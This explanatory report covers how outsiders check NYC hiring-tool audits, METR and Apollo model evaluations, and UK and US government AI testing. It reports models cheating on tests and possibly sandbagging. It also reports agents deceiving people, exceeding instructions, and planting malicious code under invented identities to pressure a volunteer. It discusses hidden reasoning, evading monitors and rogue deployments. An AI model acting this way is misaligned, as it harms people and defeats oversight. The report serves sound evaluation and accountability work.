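The 17 findings are unproven, and one company may account for several of them. All 32 companies were on the list because researchers had already found audits on their websites. The comparison therefore shows how poorly the city checked employers that had published audits, but it doesn't estimate how many others should have done so.

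The department had relied on complaints and received only two in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had also made little use of the city's technology office, which was available to help it assess tools. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga had told the council in June 2025 that her department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first".

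In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a way to find violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints will achieve little if hardly anyone complains.

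Enforcement may have become stricter since then. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, took over the department early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine stressed enforcing existing laws on AI in a speech that autumn. But his early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so the department must divide its attention between those and hiring tools.

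The audit requirement appeared unchanged in August 2026, when Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) summarized it. The council has passed *Local Law 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. In May, council member Julie Won introduced a bill that would create an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would take complaints and recommend action but could not impose penalties itself.

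### Why so few employers published

Poor visibility explains only a little of the shortage of published audits. The students who searched for audits clicked through 19 pages on average, often without success, and employers put the reports anywhere from a page footer to a careers FAQ. But when Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, wrote to employers on the researchers' behalf, the 26 replies revealed only two more audits. Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found only 31 organizations with published audits. Hidden reports are a serious obstacle for job seekers, but there can't be many hundreds of them.

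A better explanation is that employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said it did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but to prove one wrong, an investigator would need to know how much weight its recruiters gave to a score, and only the employer's staff and records can show that. Two companies can use the same tool and have different legal duties because one says its recruiters weigh the score equally with an interview. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

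This freedom also undermines enforcement by complaint. Rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part. The notice is supposed to tell them, but an employer that thinks the law doesn't apply to it doesn't send one. Complaints are therefore scarce partly because of the definition, and fixing the helpline would not end the shortage.

Sources disagree about whether the city has to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller found that it may do so but rarely does. The law's wording supports the Comptroller's view, at least on bringing cases, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and doesn't mention complaints. According to WilmerHale, the commissioner can also issue subpoenas.

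Employers also have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. Fines for using one tool unlawfully are at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case can cost much more. Posting a ratio of 0.7 would give a plaintiff evidence for such a case. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cites a crowd-sourced tracker listing 25 companies that had posted reports, two of which later removed them.

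Wright and colleagues also took the published figures as a sign of concealment, because nearly all the ratios were above 0.8, while auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. But if a tool breaks the rule whenever any group's ratio is below 0.8, the later finding that 53% of audits contain at least one such ratio roughly matches what the auditors said. The auditors' accounts of particular clients are better evidence that some employers hide their results, but they don't show how many do.

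### What the law made public and how to repair it

Before 2023, outsiders had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues have since compiled 116 audits into an open dataset, and about half contain a result that would justify a closer look. Employers published these results although nobody could punish them for the numbers. The researchers found the gaps in the data, the pooling and the random scores largely because the law required employers to publish the audits.

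Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think its main effect may be inside companies. To commission an audit, an employer has to find out what its tool does, measure the results and decide whether it needs the tool at all. One employer told them it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service also found employers giving them up. It is unknown whether this helps applicants. Nobody audits the human recruiters who take over, and they may be more biased than the software.

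Most of the proposed reforms would take decisions away from the employer. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by its output, so the law would cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool. These two changes would largely solve null compliance, because an employer with a scoring tool and no registered audit would clearly be in violation. A public register would also stop employers from replacing last year's audit with a new one at the same web address, as several have done.

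Other proposals concern the audits themselves. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to have deeper access to the tools, to report how far missing data could change each ratio, and to measure gaps at the cut-off scores employers actually use. They also want clear rules for when an auditor may say a tool has passed, and they mention licensing auditors as a further step.

Deciding what should follow from a bad result is harder. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, even a crude one. A minimum would give the audit consequences, but it would also give employers more reason to look for a lenient auditor or pool their data favourably, so it would need the stricter audit rules as well. Wright and colleagues also discuss a safe harbour, or legal protection for employers that publish honestly. This would remove the main reason to hide a result, but the city can't grant protection from federal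 claims.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but doesn't require an audit. Employers will have to tell applicants about the hiring tool and the data it uses, and courts may consider evidence of bias testing when they judge discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, but they won't have to publish the results.

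## Outside testers before release: METR and other nonprofit evaluators

AI developers can invite outsiders to test a model before release even where no law requires an audit. One of the best-known outside testers is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers took part in 12 of them, and METR produced the other three, on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, without the developers' involvement. Another well-known evaluator, Apollo Research, studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own.

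### From invitation to publication

A test before release starts when a developer offers an evaluator early access and the two sign a nondisclosure agreement. At METR, only the researchers directly involved know the company and model, and they refer to the model by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Evaluators have reason to be careful, as METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

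The evaluator then has a short time to test the model through the developer's API. METR had grey-box access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's full chain of thought and a guide to setting up the harness. It also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

The developer reads the evaluator's draft before publication. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post on Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. They informally understood that OpenAI would look only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore had editorial independence in practice, but its contract did not guarantee it, and METR warned readers not to treat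 the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR also states in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it has never meant to claim that it audited anything.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after METR spent three weeks examining whether the model could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR considered three dangers: that GPT-5 might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, that it might mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, and that it might copy itself and keep running outside human control.

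METR mainly measured the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it would succeed half the time. To calculate this, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of software tasks and records how often the model succeeds. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The GPT-5 estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, but METR thought even the upper end was far short of what the three dangers would require. METR also used an automated monitor to search 789 runs for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and found no clear evidence of it.

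These tests could still mislead if OpenAI had trained the model to hide its reasoning or could run it much more effectively in-house. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to conceal misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no tool that would drastically improve the model's performance and no evidence that contradicted METR's core results.

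METR had to take these answers on trust. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence in the results. That is reasonable, since a company takes a greater risk by giving a false answer to a precise question than by staying silent. But the public can read only summaries of the answers. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that the published report left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato added that the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions.

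METR tentatively concluded that all three dangers were unlikely, and expected this to remain true after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. OpenAI had received the interim report on 1 August, six days before the release. METR acknowledged that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act on it would already have passed.

By the time METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon had become very hard to measure. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR considered none of these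 figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An evaluator whose own test fails in this way has to depend more on the developer's figures. Models may also detect a test and change their behaviour, which weakens any result.

### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

In August 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a draft report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions of their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways this might happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It based this conclusion on three claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks,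 and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic wanted METR to judge both the argument and the passages it planned to redact.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on 28 October, about ten weeks after work officially began. METR read the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic team's critique of it and sample data from earlier tests, and sent Anthropic an assurance checklist. This time it tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective compute used in training had grown between models.

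In one of its answers, Anthropic had indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and anyone monitoring its reasoning would then miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's questions exposed a mistake the company had not noticed, but the correction depended on Anthropic's own investigation. A company that wanted to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer.

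METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned aims "instinctually", without mentioning them in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect this. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so the review offers little reassurance about later ones.

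An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had since revised its report. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, as the nondisclosure agreement required, and changed nothing. METR could not publish the company's checklist answers, but, much as a financial auditor would, it told readers that the redactions were small, clearly marked and justified. It also persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the hidden material.

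METR has continued these reviews. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report dated 11 February and the revised version it received on 3 March, with an appendix explaining how the reviews differed.

### Four companies at once

A test tied to a product launch can't show what a developer's unreleased models are doing inside the company. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead. The first Frontier Risk Report followed in May 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. The report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

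METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026). METR ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack its own systems. It also studied incidents the companies reported privately, and one of its researchers tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

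METR still relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and on their accounts of their monitoring and their use of agents. It could not know about incidents that a company had missed or withheld.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

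These conclusions are more useful than a verdict on one model, because they apply to all the agents a company was running, including unreleased ones. They are also less favourable to the companies than the GPT-5 and Opus 4 findings, which suggests that METR will publish unwelcome results. But the companies kept some control over the evidence. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence. The public report also combines findings from several companies, which makes it harder for readers to hold any one of them responsible.

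### Money and personal ties

METR accepts no payment for its assessments. It relies mainly on donations and refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. However, it uses large amounts of free computing credits from those companies for evaluations and its other research.

The rule removes the incentive that corrupted Arthur Andersen at Enron, because METR has no fee or consulting contract to lose. But METR still depends on developers for access. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model, and METR would then lose the credits and the chance to test the model early. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably buy many of the credits itself, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model.

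Apollo Research takes the opposite view of payment, saying in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay and that it generally asks clients for the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it tests, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluations. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. Fees could support many more evaluators than donations can, but Apollo's rules don't stop a client from hiring another evaluator after a harsh report.

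A pooled fund might avoid both problems. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, because donations are unpredictable and too small. This would weaken the financial link between an evaluator and a particular client, as long as the companies did not choose who received the money.

Critics are at least as concerned about personal ties. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one of the lead outside investigators of the attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Other critics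 object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

METR answers that it takes no money from the companies and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well qualified to test its models. These are fair points, but Christiano's appointment still gives METR a connection to OpenAI that it will have to manage. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, which helps readers judge the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

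The two criticisms imply different biases, since friendship with developers would make an evaluator lenient and a commitment to preventing AI catastrophes would make it alarmist. METR's findings on GPT-5, Opus 4 and Sol were mostly reassuring, which is some evidence against alarmism but doesn't rule out leniency. The best check on either bias would be a second evaluator with different backers and the same access.

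### What companies want from outside tests

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, described three functions of outside assessment. Outsiders can confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its reasoning. They can test how robust a safety claim is by using different methods or attacking the safeguards. They can also supplement the developer's staff when the developer lacks expertise or people, for instance in classified subjects. METR's review of the sabotage report was mainly confirmation, and its GPT-5 evaluation was mainly a test of robustness.

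The Forum acknowledges that confirmation has limits, since reviewers who read documents learn how a safeguard should work but not how it performs under stress, and exact replication may be impossible if it would reveal trade secrets. But it leaves the main decisions to the developer, which engages assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It also describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work and doesn't prescribe any standard. Outsiders who supplement a developer's staff can improve safety, but this is not independent verification, because they are helping with the work that someone else should check.

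Evaluators want firmer terms, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned that they already face significant limits on access. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for outside evaluations in a standard called AEF-1. METR's checklist for Anthropic shows what such conditions might cover. METR asked the company to confirm that METR could see the model's raw reasoning, that it had enough access to match the best performance the company had seen from the model, and that no one was withholding information essential to judging dangerous abilities. A developer can still refuse such conditions, and an evaluator that insists on them may lose the chance to test the model.

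### Whether companies act on what they learn

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues studied what happens after outside evaluators report their findings. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a safety hazard by the developers' own published standards. The researchers judged 179 of the 211 to be significant risks and searched for a public response from the company to each.

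They found no adequate response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted as adequate only if the company described a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and publicly attributed it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A developer that fixes a flaw quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. Anthropic's corrections to its sabotage report wouldn't count as a response either, because rewriting a risk assessment is not a safeguard. But a company's announcement doesn't prove that its repair worked. In most cases nobody outside the company can tell whether a serious finding changed anything, so the study is better evidence about public accountability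 than about safety.

Casper and colleagues compared evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as drugs, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, made a similar complaint to Curi, saying that companies' voluntary incident reporting was "only based on their goodwill". A White House official took the opposite view, telling Curi that the companies have the most expertise and can slow down their own models if they think the situation is desperate. This assumes that a company would voluntarily act against its commercial interest.

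### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can also test a released model without asking its developer. They need nobody's approval to publish, but they usually have only black-box access. A developer's terms of service may also forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which many safety tests involve, and a researcher who breaks the terms could lose their account or face a lawsuit. Models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's, largely avoid these risks because anyone can run them on their own computers.

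Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI wanted a legal safe harbour for researchers who test in good faith. Software security already has some such protections, as well as "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on security research law, argued that the existing protections need to explicitly cover bias, discrimination and other harmful outputs, since these are not security flaws in the usual sense.

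Researchers also need to know whom to tell when they find a flaw in a model. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had found ways to make models reveal personal information from their training data and to steal part of a commercial model. He said that testers of ordinary software follow set rules on whom to notify and when, but that no such rules exist for AI. A flaw in a model may affect every product built on it, so telling only the developer could leave many other companies unaware of it.

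Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure to fill this gap. Developers would publish fuller descriptions of their models, automated checks would help confirm reported flaws, and an adjudication process would settle disputes over what counts as a flaw. Adjudication matters because a developer can fairly doubt a harmful answer that appears only once in many attempts, whereas an ordinary software bug is often easy to reproduce.

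## Government testing: the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart

METR and Apollo Research need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and they rely on donors or clients for income. A government testing body has public money and can draw on the state's expertise, but it usually needs the same permission. The two best-known examples are the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a much smaller US centre in the Commerce Department, which has had three names since 2023.

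### What a public body can and can't do

Evaluators often need classified information to judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The UK institute can consult the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A private evaluator can hire former officials, but those officials aren't free to share the secrets they learned in office.

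A publicly funded evaluator doesn't need fees from the companies it tests, but its budget depends on politics. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. In six months, donors promised METR about seven times the US centre's yearly budget.

A government institute can also win the trust of several competing developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let the UK institute test models with safeguards switched off, and its staff have attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor models internally. By late 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems. Nongovernmental evaluators can win this trust too, though to a lesser degree. METR persuaded four companies to give it access to their internal models for its Frontier Risk Report.

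Neither government body has a legal right to access the models. The UK institute receives them under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as the Australian newspaper Shepparton News noted. The institute can't stop a release and has no duty to publish what it finds. A developer could respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model, as it could with METR. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers over developers, and bills in the US Congress would create an American regulator.

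### From joint tests to separate paths

Both governments founded their institutes in 2023 and first called them AI Safety Institutes. In April 2024 the institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff, according to the AI Security Institute's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*. They published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

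The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025 but continued to publish on a wide range of risks, including biological misuse, persuasion and sabotage by AI models. Its US counterpart changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and refocused it on national security risks, foreign models and the competitiveness of American companies. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI.

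CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reports that the next director, Chris Fall, left in July. Since then the acting director has been the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, which also runs the blind-data programme for benchmarks.

The two bodies still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

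### Three OpenAI models in a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must work through on its own. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

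The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the NCSC reviewed the design. In earlier ranges the builders had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find, but they left none in Zero Energy. The aim, according to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to test whether a model would discover a way through by itself.

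*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, on the range between 10 and 13 November. It also tested two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking and gave the models no internet access. Automated security controls were running, but no human defenders were watching.

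| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Headlines used the figures from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its typical run took nearly three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares passing a test with building one and doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

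Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat the Zero Energy network reliably. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the real rate is probably higher than that. But because every run used the same network, the results show how much the model's performance varies between attempts, not how many other well-defended networks it would defeat. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

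The institute disclosed that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers had intended. The models still had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

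This distinction affects how far the institute confirmed OpenAI's own rating. OpenAI had placed both Astra models at "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported the rating, particularly under the second condition. That is a reasonable reading, but the models didn't begin quite at the start of the attack, and a simulation without defenders is an easier target than a company with a security team. However, the institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might do better with internet access or other tools.

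The exercise comes close to independent verification. The institute designed its own test, chose its own methods and earns nothing if OpenAI's rating is right. It also qualified its own headline result, warning in the introduction to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

### What an outsider could repeat

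The Zero Energy test is hard to repeat because it requires access to the model and the network, although twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost only about $2,000 at the median price. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version with its cyber safeguards off, and the institute tested a pre-release snapshot that may differ from the product. The institute plans to use Zero Energy on other companies' models, so it has good reason to keep the network's details private.

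Outsiders can attempt something similar. The institute has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and parts of the other tools behind its research. OpenAI gives approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer refusals, though it still monitors their use. Such a specialist could build another hardened network and see whether the model defeats that one too. This would test the institute's conclusion, in some ways more usefully than an exact rerun, because it would add a second network. However, only someone with access to Zero Energy can find out how much the misconfiguration helped the models in the first network.

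The timing also shows how little formal power the institute had. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, four days after the tests ended, and the institute published its report on 1 December. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests and extra checks on people who wanted wider access. The institute's findings may have contributed to these measures, but OpenAI had begun strengthening its safeguards earlier, when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level.

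### When the institute's own test went wrong

In July 2026 the UK institute reported a failure in its own testing: during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had acted against real people and organizations on the open internet. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the most serious case, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

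The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to find out the most the models could do. The agents didn't break out of their test environment. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The institute stressed that the overwhelming majority of runs went as intended, which is true of the 122 runs as a whole. Judging by the figures, 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included such actions, compared with 1 of 35 for Sol. The 21% is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

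The behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days. On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within about an hour. They detected it through general network monitoring because the institute had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

The test itself was partly at fault, because in a number of runs a badly configured prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the institute's technical report lists five possible factors, including that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The institute wrote that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited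 that judgement quickly enough. It had some warning, because a week before the incident was discovered it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The institute explained this in more detail than most developers do. It published its mistakes, informed GitHub, which hosts the software project, contacted others who were affected and began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. It promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are set up correctly. Further posts in October covered the security changes, the remaining work and the reasons for Mythos 5's behaviour. The Zero Energy test in November ran entirely without internet access but had its own configuration error.

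Yet the institute was investigating itself when it concluded that it was "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". An outsider should make that judgement. The institute said it intended to have METR review it independently, but the two had not settled the scope when the report appeared. METR is well qualified, but it also depends for model access on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models and filters were part of what went wrong. A public inspector with the right to demand records would be better placed to assess the institute and both companies.

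### CAISSI and the White House

The US centre has become less open during the same period. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. A government can still act on unpublished results, for example by warning a developer or protecting its own networks. But the public can't learn what the centre found or whether it has been testing the right things, so unpublished evaluations add nothing to public accountability.

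On 8 November Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Her sources, two former government officials, spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told Burke that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make such policy. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding and support.

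The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI, according to the story ABC News carried. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers and would keep the United States ahead in the technology so that Americans benefit from it. The statement neither confirms nor denies the reporting arrangement. The account relies on two unnamed people and includes no example of an altered finding, so it shows a risk to the centre's independence but doesn't establish that anyone has interfered with its work.

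A government evaluator can be independent of the companies and still depend on ministers. Like CAISI, the UK institute is part of a ministry, and a future government could tell it to publish less. Because it publishes regularly, outsiders would have some chance of noticing. CAISI's critics have less evidence, because an informal arrangement leaves few public records and the centre's reports have stopped appearing.

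The public also lacked the text of the administration's voluntary AI security framework. In September, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right had sent a letter urging the White House to release it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what a company has agreed to do, so they can't check whether it has done it. The same month, Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

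### Common rules for evaluators

The United States remains a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of the UK institute, CAISSI, and bodies from seven other countries and the European Union. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 as the network completed its first best-practice document. The network formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, so it too has dropped "safety" from its name.

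The document asks an evaluator to state the purpose of a test in advance and define exactly what it measures. During the test, the evaluator should keep full logs of what the model received, what it answered and how any AI judge scored the answers. The evaluator should also record the model version, the company serving it, the code, the settings, and whether safeguards were on and why, and should label each run as trial or final. Published results seldom include all the basic settings, so an evaluator who followed these rules and published the records would disclose far more than is usual now.

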